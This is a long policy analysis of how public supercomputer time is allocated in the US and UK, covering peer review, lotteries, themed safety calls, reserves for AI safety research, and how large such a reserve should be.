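The Energy Department's INCITE programme supports work that researchers cannot do on smaller machines. It allocates up to 60% of the available time on Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. A second competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, allocates 30%, and the laboratories' directors allocate the remaining 10%. INCITE measures awards in node-hours. A node is one of the linked computers that make up each machine, and each Frontier node has four GPUs.

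Figures for the 2026 awards come from *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026). Some projects received time on more than one machine. INCITE has since dropped Polaris, an older Argonne system.

| Machine | Node-hours requested | Node-hours awarded | Projects | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 82 million | 37 million | 50 | 700,000 |
| Aurora | 53 million | 29.3 million | 37 | 780,000 |
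| Polaris | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | 15 | 150,000 |

The average Frontier award was 827,000 node-hours, or about 3.3 million GPU-hours. That is more than twice the largest award in Britain's Open Access call, though Frontier's GPUs are older. INCITE tells applicants that an average award is worth several million dollars.

Each proposal goes through separate scientific and technical reviews. A panel of outside scientists from the same discipline judges its merit and likely impact, with a second panel on data and AI where needed. INCITE (2026) asks the scientific panel, among other things, how important the problem is and how the work compares with other research in its field. The panel also considers the team's qualifications. Specialists at the computing centres judge whether the team can use the machine well. Using the INCITE (2026) questionnaire, they study test runs of the team's code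 to decide whether the work needs such a large machine and whether the plan is reasonable.

A committee of laboratory managers then makes the awards. It starts from the scientific rankings and uses the technical reviews to check that the best projects are ready to run. When requests exceed supply, it funds fewer projects instead of cutting every award by formula. It can trim an award, but it tries to leave enough hours for a significant result. Applicants must therefore link each set of runs to a milestone, so the committee can see what a smaller award would achieve. The Energy Department has the final say on every project.

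The scientific and technical reviews catch different problems. A brilliant proposal would waste an expensive machine if its code ran badly on thousands of GPUs, and a scientific panel might not notice. The technical review could be simpler for AI safety projects. Many consist of hundreds of small training runs, and INCITE advises applicants that such work probably doesn't qualify if a smaller machine could finish it in reasonable time.

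INCITE judged 88% of the 142 proposals for 2026, or about 125, to be good enough for an award. It gave awards to 75 and turned down around 50 other good proposals because it had no more computing time to allocate.

### Britain's Open Access call, step by step

The summer 2026 call for time on Isambard-AI used distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's applications. It also used partial randomisation, which means drawing lots among applications that have passed a quality threshold. The rules for the process came from the *AI open access call* and the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*.

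1. **Application.** Each project lead could submit one application, with no limit on the number from any organisation. Applying meant agreeing to act as a reviewer. The call closed on 17 July.
2. **Eligibility check.** UKRI staff checked that the applicant qualified and that the project fell within the scope of the call.
3. **Reviews.** Each applicant received up to five other applications, with three to four weeks to review them. UKRI automatically rejected the application of anyone who missed the deadline.
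4. **Scores.** Reviewers gave each application between one and five stars, with comments of at least 250 words recommended. Three stars meant good but with weaknesses, and five meant no weaknesses at all. The criteria were fit with the priority areas and credible results, ambition or novelty, a proven need for more compute, and responsible conduct of research.
5. **Tiers.** UKRI sorted the applications into a top, a middle and a bottom tier.
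6. **The draw.** The top tier had first claim on the hours, with a draw if there were too few to go round. The middle tier then entered a draw for whatever remained.
7. **Final decision.** Staff of UKRI and the business department decided on the awards. The earliest start date was 24 August.

The first project could therefore start 38 days after the deadline. The reviews took three to four weeks of that, leaving 10 to 17 days for everything else.

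Applicants who review each other's proposals could improve their own chances by marking down their rivals. UKRI deals with this by dividing applications into pools, each with its own share of the 8 million GPU-hours. Applicants in pool A review applications from pool B, so a low score leaves more hours for other projects in pool B but none for the reviewer. In the rules for the earlier Innovator call, UKRI's *AIRR access* (2025) also warned that applicants who wrote consistently poor reviews might lose their own chance of an award.

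With separate budgets, an application could miss out in a pool that happens to contain many excellent projects, even though it would have won easily in a pool with few. Assigning applications at random to large pools makes such differences smaller.

### Ten applications through the tiers and the draw

Suppose one pool has ten applications and a budget of 2 million GPU-hours, a quarter of the whole call. The guidance gives no cut-off scores, so this example assumes a mean of at least 4.5 stars for the top tier and 3.5 for the middle. It also assumes that officials skip a drawn project if it requests more hours than are left, and go on to the next.

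| Application | GPU-hours requested | Stars | Mean | Tier | Chance of an award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.8 | Top | Certain |
| B | 600,000 | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.6 | Top | Certain |
| C | 100,000 | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.6 | Top | Certain |
| D | 500,000 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 4.4 | Middle | 50% |
| E | 300,000 | 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.2 | Middle | 50% |
| F | 50,000 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | Middle | Certain |
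| G | 800,000 | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3.8 | Middle | 25% |
| H | 200,000 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 3.6 | Middle | 50% |
| I | 1,400,000 | 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.2 | Bottom | None |
| J | 150,000 | 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.2 | Rejected | None |

J's score would have put it in the middle tier, but UKRI rejects it because its project lead sent in reviews late. The three top-tier projects request 1.1 million hours in total and get all of them without a draw. That leaves 900,000 hours for the middle-tier projects, which request 1.85 million.

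Officials draw the middle-tier projects in random order and get E, G, F, D, H. E takes 300,000 hours, which leaves 600,000. G needs 800,000, so officials skip it. F takes 50,000 and D takes 500,000. Only 50,000 hours remain, too few for H. Six projects have won 1.95 million hours in total, and the list goes to UKRI and the department for a final decision.

The last column of the table covers every possible order of the draw. Each project is equally likely to be drawn first, but their chances of an award are far from equal. F always wins because its small request fits into whatever the others leave. G can win only if it is drawn before D, E and H, which happens a quarter of the time. G has a better score than H but half its chance of an award. Project I would have reached the middle tier if one reviewer had given it five stars instead of three, but it still could not have won because it requests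 more than the 900,000 hours on offer.

The rule for requests that don't fit therefore matters as much as the draw. A programme could offer G the 600,000 hours left when its turn came, if G could do something useful with them. It could also hold separate draws for large and small requests. Either way, it should publish the rule before the call opens, since applicants who know officials skip large requests will ask for less.

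A single reviewer can make a large difference. One more star from one reviewer would have raised application D's mean to 4.6 and its chance of an award from 50% to 100%.

### How far reviewers agree, and whether lotteries help

Experiments suggest that a submission's rating often depends on who reviews it. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about a quarter of them, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. A larger repeat in 2021 gave similar results. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, later concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

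Grant reviewers may agree even less. In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found no real agreement between reviewers of the same application. All the applications were fairly strong, though, and reviewers agree less when applications are similar in quality.

XSEDE's manual gives a more favourable account of its own reviewers, reporting that an analysis of their ratings found them consistent across the committee. Reviewers could revise their ratings after discussing them, which would raise agreement however far apart they had started. But reviewers of compute requests also have firmer evidence than reviewers of conference papers, because they can check whether a team has calculated its GPU-hours correctly and whether its code runs efficiently. Agreement is probably higher on technical readiness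 than on scientific promise.

Partial randomisation makes sense if reviewers can spot weak applications but cannot reliably rank the good ones. Reviewers remove the weak applications, and a draw decides among the rest. INCITE's committee had to turn down about 50 good proposals for 2026, and some of those choices may have been close to arbitrary. A draw also takes less time than arguing over near-ties, and it gives a famous laboratory no advantage once its application is in the draw. It can also serve as an experiment, since winners and losers differ only by chance.

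Critics reply that a draw discards information. Reviewers' rankings are noisy, but an application with a mean score of 4.4 is still more likely to be good than one with 3.6, and a draw gives both the same chance. A draw also prevents officials from balancing the awards, for example by avoiding three projects on the same question. Unsuccessful applicants learn only that they were unlucky, which doesn't help them improve. These objections are stronger when the middle tier is wide. UKRI partly answers them by giving its top tier priority, and a programme could go further by giving higher-scoring applications more tickets in the draw.

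Researchers seem willing to accept lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013 for a scheme that funds unconventional ideas. Mengyao Liu and colleagues published a survey of its applicants in 2020, in which 63% supported the lottery and 25% opposed it. Support was higher among those who had won. The survey was small and did not measure whether the lottery led to better research.

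Some direct evidence supports distributed review. The European Southern Observatory, which receives far more requests for its telescopes than it has nights available, tested the method on its own applicants. Wolfgang Kerzendorf and colleagues reported in 2020 that the results were statistically the same as those of a conventional panel. Like a public compute provider, the observatory awards time on a shared machine and has to choose quickly. However, the reviewers in that trial were astronomers judging astronomy. Applicants to the British call came from fields as different as fusion and medicine, and were told in the guidance that they might review work outside their discipline.

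In its guidance for another call, UKRI (2026) cites the observatory and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation as successes, and notes that the Dutch Research Council is running its own trial. UKRI argues that distributed review draws on more reviewers, gives each application more reviews and shortens the process. But UKRI is promoting the scheme, and its own evaluation is unfinished. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), part of UKRI, will use distributed review for its large grants, and AHRC (2026) has promised that the UK Metascience Unit will evaluate the process and its results. Stafford (2026) describes a wider programme in which research funders test both distributed review and partial randomisation and share what they learn.

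Separate pools also leave some problems unsolved. A company may have to show its plans to a competitor. The British rules require reviewers to keep applications confidential and declare conflicts of interest, but a firm cannot tell whether a rival has remembered an idea. Reviewers also have little reason to take care, because their own award depends only on delivering reviews that are on time and not obviously bad. The rules ban AI-written reviews to protect confidentiality, but a chatbot can write 250 plausible words in seconds, and the guidance mentions no way to detect them.

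### Speed, cost and established users

The American and British systems differ most in how long a researcher has to wait.

| Route | From deadline to earliest start | Chances to apply | Main reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore and Discover | Usually days (no deadline) | Any time | Machine operators |
| ACCESS Maximize | About 2 months | Twice a year | Volunteer committee |
| INCITE | About 7½ months | Once a year | 109 outside experts and centre staff |
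| AIRR Open Access | 5½ weeks | When UKRI opens a call | Other applicants |

These times leave out the wait for a deadline. A researcher who had an idea the day after INCITE's June 2026 deadline could not apply until 2027 or start until early 2028, more than 19 months later. For Maximize the equivalent wait is about eight months. INCITE's calendar suits physics problems that will still matter in three years, but it would work very badly for testing a newly released AI model, which the developer would probably have replaced before the test began. INCITE applicants who need quick access can ask the laboratories' directors for a small award at any time of year.

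Britain has tried hardest to allocate compute quickly. *AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026) gives a target of "days to weeks" from idea to access. According to Alam, the programme launched five calls in about six months, and its application portal handled around 900 projects between July 2025 and February 2026. But irregular calls also cause delay, because a group that misses one cannot know when the next will open. Publishing dates for quarterly calls would let groups plan hiring and experiments around them.

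Distributed review moves the work of reviewing from a recruited panel to applicants, who hope to benefit. It saves the programme the money and weeks needed to recruit a panel, but it takes more reading per application. If a careful review takes three hours, an applicant with five to write spends 15 hours on them, whether or not the application succeeds. XSEDE used about three reviewers per request, which would take nine hours at the same rate, and it also paid for flights and hotels. Spending 15 hours on reviews is reasonable for an award of at least 50,000 GPU-hours, worth $150,000 at $3 each. It would be too much for a 10,000-hour Gateway award, which staff can check themselves.

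All the systems favour established users to some extent. At ACCESS, a researcher with a reviewed grant skips the review of scientific merit and can hold one allocation for each grant. If the machines are full, an NSF grant also protects the award from the deepest cuts. These rules have good reasons behind them, since they avoid judging the same science twice and direct hours to teams with paid staff to use them. But the rules also carry over any bias in the grant system, and they help fewer people when NSF makes fewer grants.

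INCITE renewed 19 of 20 continuing projects for 2026 and accepted 46% of new proposals. Renewals succeeded more often partly because those teams had already won a competition and met their milestones. To bring in new people, INCITE reserves 10% of its computing time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate who have never led an INCITE project. The panels judged 89% of early-career proposals good enough for an award, almost the same as for all proposals, but only 13 of the 37 early-career applicants succeeded (35%), compared with 53% of all applicants. Many of their proposals may have been good but not ranked high enough to win an award, and their success rate might have been even lower without the reserved time.

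Britain's reviewers can see the names of a team's members but do not score its reputation. They score previous use of GPUs, which is a fair test of readiness but hard for a newcomer to pass. Trial awards such as Gateway and Explore are therefore an essential part of peer review, because new groups can get them without competing against experienced teams and use them to produce the test results that reviewers will later ask for.

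## Giving safety research priority

In an ordinary call for applications, safety projects compete with fusion and drug discovery projects for the same computing hours, and peer reviewers choose the best. A programme can give safety research priority by running a themed call, giving safety extra weight in the scoring, reserving hours for a specialist body to allocate, or letting urgent work go ahead of everything else. Governments have used all four methods on public machines, though not always for safety.

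### Themed calls and NAIRR's first round

NAIRR opened in 2024 with a themed call. The NAIRR Pilot's instructions gave first place to projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and listed five kinds of aim:

- testing, evaluating and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail
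- finding ways to assure that a model follows societal values and safety guarantees

Proposals on healthcare, the environment, infrastructure and AI education had second priority, and researchers in other fields could also apply. Reviewers judged proposals on their fit with the theme and on practical criteria such as readiness and the need for advanced computing. NAIRR expected projects to finish within six months.

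The National AI Research Resource pilot announced 35 awards in May 2024. According to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), 27 projects received time on NSF-funded machines and eight on the department's own. Some studied the safety and security of language models, or ways to train models without exposing private data. Others used AI to map permafrost from satellite images or to identify agricultural pests. The University of California, San Francisco won time to pretrain a model on clinical notes with patients' identities removed (UCSF, 2024). Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* describes three awards, one each for AI models that stand in for large simulations, climate research tools and trustworthy AI in science.

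The department's announcement gives no count by theme, but these examples show that a safety call supported a good deal of applied science. The call's wording made this likely, because almost all AI researchers want their models to be more accurate and reliable, and applicants who could not claim that aim could still apply in the second group.

The NAIRR pilot gave safety research priority for only one round. The next call opened on the day of that round's awards, and ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from Argonne's computing facility, describes it as open to projects related to advancing AI research. Reviews became monthly and awards grew to 12 months. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had created the pilot. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, eight months after NAIRR widened its call. Interpretability, security and trust now make up one focus area among several.

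A themed call is quick to set up and makes the programme's priorities clear to researchers. It also lets reviewers compare similar projects. However, the priority ends when the call does, and a group that needs to hire an engineer first cannot respond in time. There may also be too few good safety proposals. If a call offers 2 million GPU-hours and good safety proposals need only 1 million, the programme must either support weak projects or leave hours unused. NAIRR avoided this by accepting good projects from other fields as a second choice. A programme that does the same should publish how many hours went to safety projects and how many to other fields, so that others can check whether safety came first.

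### Extra weight in scoring

A programme can also keep one open call and add a bonus to the scores of safety projects. Reviewers for Britain's calls already do something similar for other subjects by scoring how well an application fits the priority areas.

The effect of a bonus depends on where the cut-offs fall. In the earlier example of ten applications, project D had a mean of 4.4 stars and a 50% chance of an award. A safety bonus of 0.1 stars would have lifted it into the top tier and guaranteed it an award. The same bonus would have left project G, at 3.8 stars, in the middle tier with a 25% chance. A programme that uses partial randomisation could instead give safety projects extra tickets in the draw. If four equal projects were competing for one place, giving a safety project two tickets would raise its chance from 25% to 40% and lower each of the others' chances to 20%.

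A bonus for safety projects leaves no compute hours unused, and the projects still have to be good. But the programme cannot know in advance how much compute will go to safety, so it cannot promise researchers any particular amount. A bonus also rewards applicants who add a paragraph about safety to a project they had already planned. Under distributed peer review, the reviewer judging that paragraph may work in an unrelated field, such as fusion physics. A modest bonus is therefore best used to settle near-ties, with specialists deciding who gets it.

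### The AI Security Institute's reserved track

Britain has given safety research priority by reserving public compute for the AI Security Institute, a government body. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees the institute, along with the Sovereign AI Unit, dedicated access to the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The institute uses its time to evaluate large AI models, analyse risks from the most advanced ones, and red-team models by trying to make them misbehave. It decides how to divide that time.

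AIRR's open calls have had different priorities. The table draws on the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) and *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), and on UKRI's calls.

| Call | Closed | Priority areas |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI launch | July 2025 | Fundamental AI research (especially robots and other embodied AI), biosciences, materials discovery, defence and national security |
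| AI for Science | December 2025 | Materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology, AI-driven discovery |
| Innovator | January 2026 | Novel AI work, especially for the government's five missions, such as economic growth and the health service |
| Open Access | July 2026 | The same six areas as AI for Science |

None of the four includes AI safety. So the government has given its own safety staff priority on AIRR, while outside safety researchers have had to compete under criteria written for other subjects.

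The AI Security Institute does support outside researchers through a separate fund, the Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute offers grants of typically £50,000 to £1 million, with computing time on Amazon's cloud. The UK government valued the cloud credits at up to £5 million. At $3 per GPU-hour and $1.30 to the pound, that would buy about 2.2 million GPU-hours, or almost 5% of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum. Total support for the project had reached £27 million when the institute announced the first 60 grants. Combining cash and compute suits groups that also need to pay an engineer.

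A specialist body knows which safety questions are open, and it can start testing a new model on the day it gets access. It also doesn't have to explain dangerous findings to a panel of competing applicants. But it may favour its own ideas, and without competition it has little reason to ask whether some of its compute would do more good elsewhere. Outsiders also can't judge the track without knowing its size, and the roadmap gives no figure for the institute's share. techUK, a trade association, welcomed the roadmap but wanted more detail on the new allocation model.

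A programme could get most of the benefits by splitting its reserve between the specialist body and an open competition. The body would have a published number of hours for its own tests and would provide reviewers for the competition, which would allocate the rest.

### Emergency priority and the COVID-19 consortium

The fastest large reallocation of public computing to one topic came in the first weeks of the pandemic, when IBM, the White House, the Energy Department and NSF set up the Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022) describe its creation in *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*. They all helped run the consortium, so this is an insiders' account.

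IBM took the idea to the White House on 17 March 2020. Two days later, the organisers asked the team behind XSEDE, NSF's allocation system at the time, to handle applications. The process was ready by 22 March, when President Trump announced the consortium. The first proposal arrived on 24 March and the first project started on 26 March. By 9 May researchers had submitted 100 proposals. Slides from the Department of Energy show 50 active projects on 15 May, less than eight weeks after the launch.

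Companies, universities and laboratories joined the consortium without formal legal agreements. They accepted a short statement that they would provide machines and expertise for free, at their own risk. The consortium grew to 43 members, with more than 50,000 GPUs between them.

Scientists reviewed each proposal for its potential benefit to the pandemic response, its feasibility, its need for a supercomputer, the team's experience and the resources requested. Paul Dabbar, then the under secretary of energy for science, told DCD, a data-centre trade publication, that the review generally took about three days, compared with three months for a typical grant. A second committee matched successful proposals to machines, and teams usually got accounts in another day or two. The consortium reviewed over 200 proposals and supported more than 115 projects before it stopped taking requests in May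 2022.

Existing institutions made this speed possible, and a country without a system for allocating compute could not have built one in a week. XSEDE already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year, and each machine's owner had a process for admitting users. In an account published by Harvard's Belfer Center, an organiser describes the consortium as a fast track into those processes.

By the end of 2021 the projects had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other outputs. One team at the University of Tennessee identified three approved drugs that stopped the live virus from infecting cells, and two of the compounds it found reached clinical trials. But Brase and colleagues call the direct effect on the course of the pandemic "mixed". Projects closest to patients did worst, because the teams had less experience of supercomputers, could not easily use patient data and had weak links to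 front-line medical staff. The organisers regretted not involving health agencies earlier. They also had no shared accounting system to show how much of the donated time researchers used.

The UK government lists public health threats and security scenarios among the crises for which it would use its AI Research Resource (AIRR). A fast track for AI safety would need to connect researchers with the people who could act on the results, such as the developers of the affected models. Few safety projects are emergencies. A new attack that works on many widely used models might justify fast-track access, but a long-running study of how models represent false statements would not.

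Emergency priority is easy to overuse, so a programme should set limits on it before an emergency occurs. It could name the official who declares an emergency, cap priority use at 5% of a month's capacity and end the priority after 30 days unless the official renews it. On Isambard-AI, with 80% of capacity delivered to users, the cap would be about 160,000 GPU-hours. The programme could also approve a few teams in advance, since the consortium's organisers wished they had arranged permission to use government machines before the crisis.

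### What counts as safety research

Every form of priority needs a rule for who qualifies. NAIRR's five aims are too broad for this purpose. The Alignment Project's wording is much narrower, covering ways to reduce safety and security risks "from misaligned systems", but it is too narrow for a whole programme because it excludes work on people who misuse a model that does exactly what they ask. A better starting point is research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. That definition still depends on applicants' stated aims, and a reserve gives them a reason to describe ordinary AI research as safety research.

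In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how often safety researchers' measures would also reward ordinary progress in capability. They use the term for presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that runs a computing cluster for safety research.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, calculated from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is the weighted combination of results that best separates the models (the first principal component), and it captured about 71% of the variation between them. They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the capability ranking. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four models differ by one place,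 so the sum of squared differences is 4. Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8, or 80%. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and −100% would mean exactly reversed rankings, with the most capable model ranked least safe.

| Benchmark | A higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Better answers about long texts (used to study oversight) | 88.8% |
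| ETHICS | More knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Better conversation, as judged by another model | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Fewer stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | More resistance to prompts that get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

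About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low. A company could raise its score on TruthfulQA or ETHICS just by training a larger model. Larger models did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge, so general progress will not solve those problems, and public support is more likely to make a difference there.

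Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one source of safetywashing, because researchers have an incentive to describe capability work in terms that appeal to safety funders. They recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

A programme should not turn that figure into an automatic rule, because the correlation describes differences between models, and an applicant usually wants to know what a method does to one model. One example from the study is calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across chat models, but it can still show which of two methods improves a single model's calibration. Root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% and is safer for comparing models.

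The models in the study are also more than two years old, and correlations change. The team thinks that some older robustness tests once measured something distinct from capability but now mostly track it. The team left out interpretability and hidden backdoors because those areas had no established benchmarks, so a strict cut-off at 40% would exclude some new research only because it has no correlation to report. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since randomly generated scores would have one too.

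Some safety research also makes models more capable. A model that follows instructions more faithfully, for example, is both easier to control and more useful to customers. Excluding all such work would rule out much alignment research, so it makes more sense to ask how much a project improves safety compared with capability.

### A sample eligibility test

Two specialists could decide most cases from one page of answers to these questions.

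1. What serious harm does the project address, and how would a good result make it less likely?
2. What will the team measure, and would a more capable model score better without the team's method?
3. Will the team compare results with and without the method, on the same model and with the same amount of compute?
4. How much does the team expect the method to improve general capability?
5. Who could use the result, and how will they get it?

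A project would qualify if it answered the first three questions convincingly and any gain in capability was a side effect. Evaluation and interpretability studies often have no method to compare, so they could answer the third question with a plan for checking that their findings hold on other models. The specialists would send applications that didn't qualify to the ordinary call, where they might still receive compute time. Qualifying projects would still be screened, because some safety projects deliberately create dangerous behaviour.

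Suppose three teams apply.

The first project qualifies for priority. Its team requests 100,000 GPU-hours to pretrain a model five times, with and without text about dangerous biology, and test what each version knows about the subject. More capable models tend to know more about it, so general progress could not explain a lower score. The team will also check whether the models trained without that text do worse at ordinary tasks.

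The second team wants 400,000 GPU-hours to build a "more truthful" model. Its current model, with 7 billion parameters, answers 50% of TruthfulQA correctly. In a small trial, a 14-billion-parameter model with the team's new method scored 62%, but a model of the same size without the method scored 60%. Only 2 of the 12 points came from the method, and the rest came from the larger model. The project doesn't qualify, but it might if the team asked for fewer hours to test whether the 2-point gain is real.

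The third team asks for 150,000 GPU-hours to train a critic, a model that points out mistakes in code written by AI. In a pilot, human reviewers found 50% of planted security flaws on their own and 70% with the critic's help. The team also plans to use the critic's comments to train a better coding model. The specialists could approve 100,000 hours for the study of human reviewers and send the request for the other 50,000, for the coding model, to the ordinary call. The critic may still help someone build a better coding model later, but the team would use the reserved hours to gather evidence about oversight.

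### A model of safety compute inside a company

Once a programme can tell which projects qualify, it must decide how much compute to set aside for them. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a similar choice for a single AI company and asks who should give up compute when a regulator wants more of it for safety.

At the start, the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Over 18 months, its AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. If the company continues at full speed, there is a 75% probability that humans permanently lose control. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as assumptions rather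 than estimates.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later risk by e^−S, so adding about 0.69 to S halves the risk from then on. At the starting safety share of 5%, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, s, so the speed of learning relative to the start is ½ + ½√(s / 5%). Doubling the share to 10% makes learning 21% faster, and nearly tripling it to 14.8% makes it 36% faster.

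The regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If customers give up compute at a constant rate, the safety share can rise to 14.8%, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Giving safety more of its compute early cuts the probability to 51%, because early knowledge reduces all later risk. If the probability at full speed is 25%, giving safety more of its compute early cuts it to 14%.

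Gan's main result is about whether compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers keeps research on schedule. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will eventually free up. In the baseline, it is better to take compute from customers if they would get more than 63.5% of the compute once research is finished, and from capability research if they would get less. This threshold is very sensitive to how Gan values customer services. It falls to 43% under one alternative and rises to 240% under another, in which case the compute should always come from capability research because customers' share cannot exceed 100%.

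Most of this does not apply to a public supercomputer such as Isambard-AI, which has no paying customers whose services a regulator could ration. Taking hours from a fusion project does not slow the companies that build the most advanced models, so it gives safety researchers no extra time before more advanced models arrive. The 14.8% share follows from assumptions about one hypothetical company, so it does not show what share of a public supercomputer safety research should get.

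Diminishing returns probably apply, because the best safety projects would get the first reserved hours. Gan's results also support careful work on eligibility. Under 13 sets of assumptions, Gan tested rules that a regulator fixes before knowing how safety research works. In the ten sets where safety compute did not also advance capability, the chosen rule came within 0.28 percentage points of the best choice with full information. In the other three, the gap reached 5.9 points under the 11.5% limit when customers could use all the compute that research freed. That gap disappeared if the regulator first learned whether safety work advances capability, but learning whether safety research was unusually weak did not reduce it.

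### How large a reserve should be

The simplest way to size a reserve for safety research is as a share of the machine's capacity. If the operator delivers 80% of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum of 47.7 million GPU-hours, users get 38.2 million. A 10% reserve is then about 3.8 million GPU-hours, enough for 76 projects of 50,000 hours each or 38 projects of 100,000 hours each. The same reserve would cover only two of the largest Open Access awards, with about 1 million hours left over.

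That calculation shows what 10% would provide, but not whether safety researchers need it. A second estimate starts from the projects. Suppose that in one year the following applications are eligible, good and short of compute.

| Type of project | Number | GPU-hours each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a medium-sized model several times | 12 | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
| Hundreds of training runs | 20 | 30,000 | 600,000 |
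| Small studies by researchers with no GPUs | 40 | 2,500 | 100,000 |
| **Total** | **72** | | **1.9 million** |

These 72 projects need only 5% of the delivered hours, half of the proposed reserve. Nearly two-thirds of those hours would go to 12 groups, so the estimate depends heavily on how many teams can pretrain a model. As another rough check, if each holder of the Alignment Project's first 60 grants used 50,000 GPU-hours, they would need 3 million in total, or about 8% of the delivered hours. But the project also funds disciplines such as cognitive science, and some of those researchers will need very little compute.

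Counting raw requests would give a much higher figure. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months for its reserved hours on AIRR. Applicants requested more than 67 million GPU-hours, about 21 months of Isambard-AI's total capacity at 80% utilisation. Free compute attracts large requests, some from firms that could pay for it, so a programme should count only the applications that pass its tests.

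Gan cites three figures for safety's share of AI resources. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then over four years on aligning highly advanced AI. Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The companies' shares are a poor guide for a public programme, because companies are responsible for the safety of the models they sell, while public computers are mostly used for other sciences.

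A fixed percentage can also become far too large. The UK government plans to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaflops by 2030, where one exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second. A 10% share would grow from 2.1 to 42 exaflops, twice the whole resource in 2025. The number of safety researchers able to use it is unlikely to grow twentyfold in five years. A reserve set in GPU-hours and reviewed every year would be better.

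Reserved hours are unavailable to other users, so unused time should return to the general queue quickly. A reserve of 3.8 million GPU-hours provides about 950,000 each quarter. If eligible projects claim only 600,000, the programme could release the other 350,000 before the quarter begins. A sensible first-year reserve for Isambard-AI would be about 2 million GPU-hours, close to the estimate from projects. The programme could enlarge the reserve if good safety applications missed out, and shrink it if reviewers were funding weak ones.

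### Leaving topics to researchers

Some scientists would object to any reserve, because they think researchers choose topics better than officials do. Michael Polanyi made the classic case in *The Republic of Science* (1962), comparing scientists to people working together on a huge jigsaw puzzle. Each watches which pieces the others place and looks for one that now fits, and Polanyi argued that no supervisor could direct them as well. Britain's Higher Education and Research Act 2017 reflects a similar idea, the Haldane principle, under which decisions on individual proposals are best made after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review.

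This objection has some merit for AI safety. The field is young, and nobody knows which methods will work on much more capable models. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to what a safety benchmark measured, so officials who use such arguments to decide which work to favour will often be wrong. A reserve also protects weak projects from competition. Most safety groups run short of people or data before GPUs, and a good group that does lack compute might win enough GPU time in an open call anyway.

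Public programmes already favour some topics, so a safety group can lose points for poor fit with Britain's priority areas rather than for the quality of its ideas. Companies also have too little incentive to fund safety research, because a safer AI system benefits many people who never pay its developer. This is an economic reason for public support, but it applies equally to vaccines and clean energy, and it does not determine how many GPU-hours safety should get.

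Polanyi's argument is strongest against officials choosing between particular questions or methods, which a reserve doesn't require. The programme can set the number of hours and define eligible work, then let reviewers who know the field choose the projects. It should accept any method that could plausibly reduce serious harm, including ones the specialist body dislikes. Publishing the reasons for each eligibility decision would let researchers challenge a definition that had become too narrow.

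## Vetting users and their institutions

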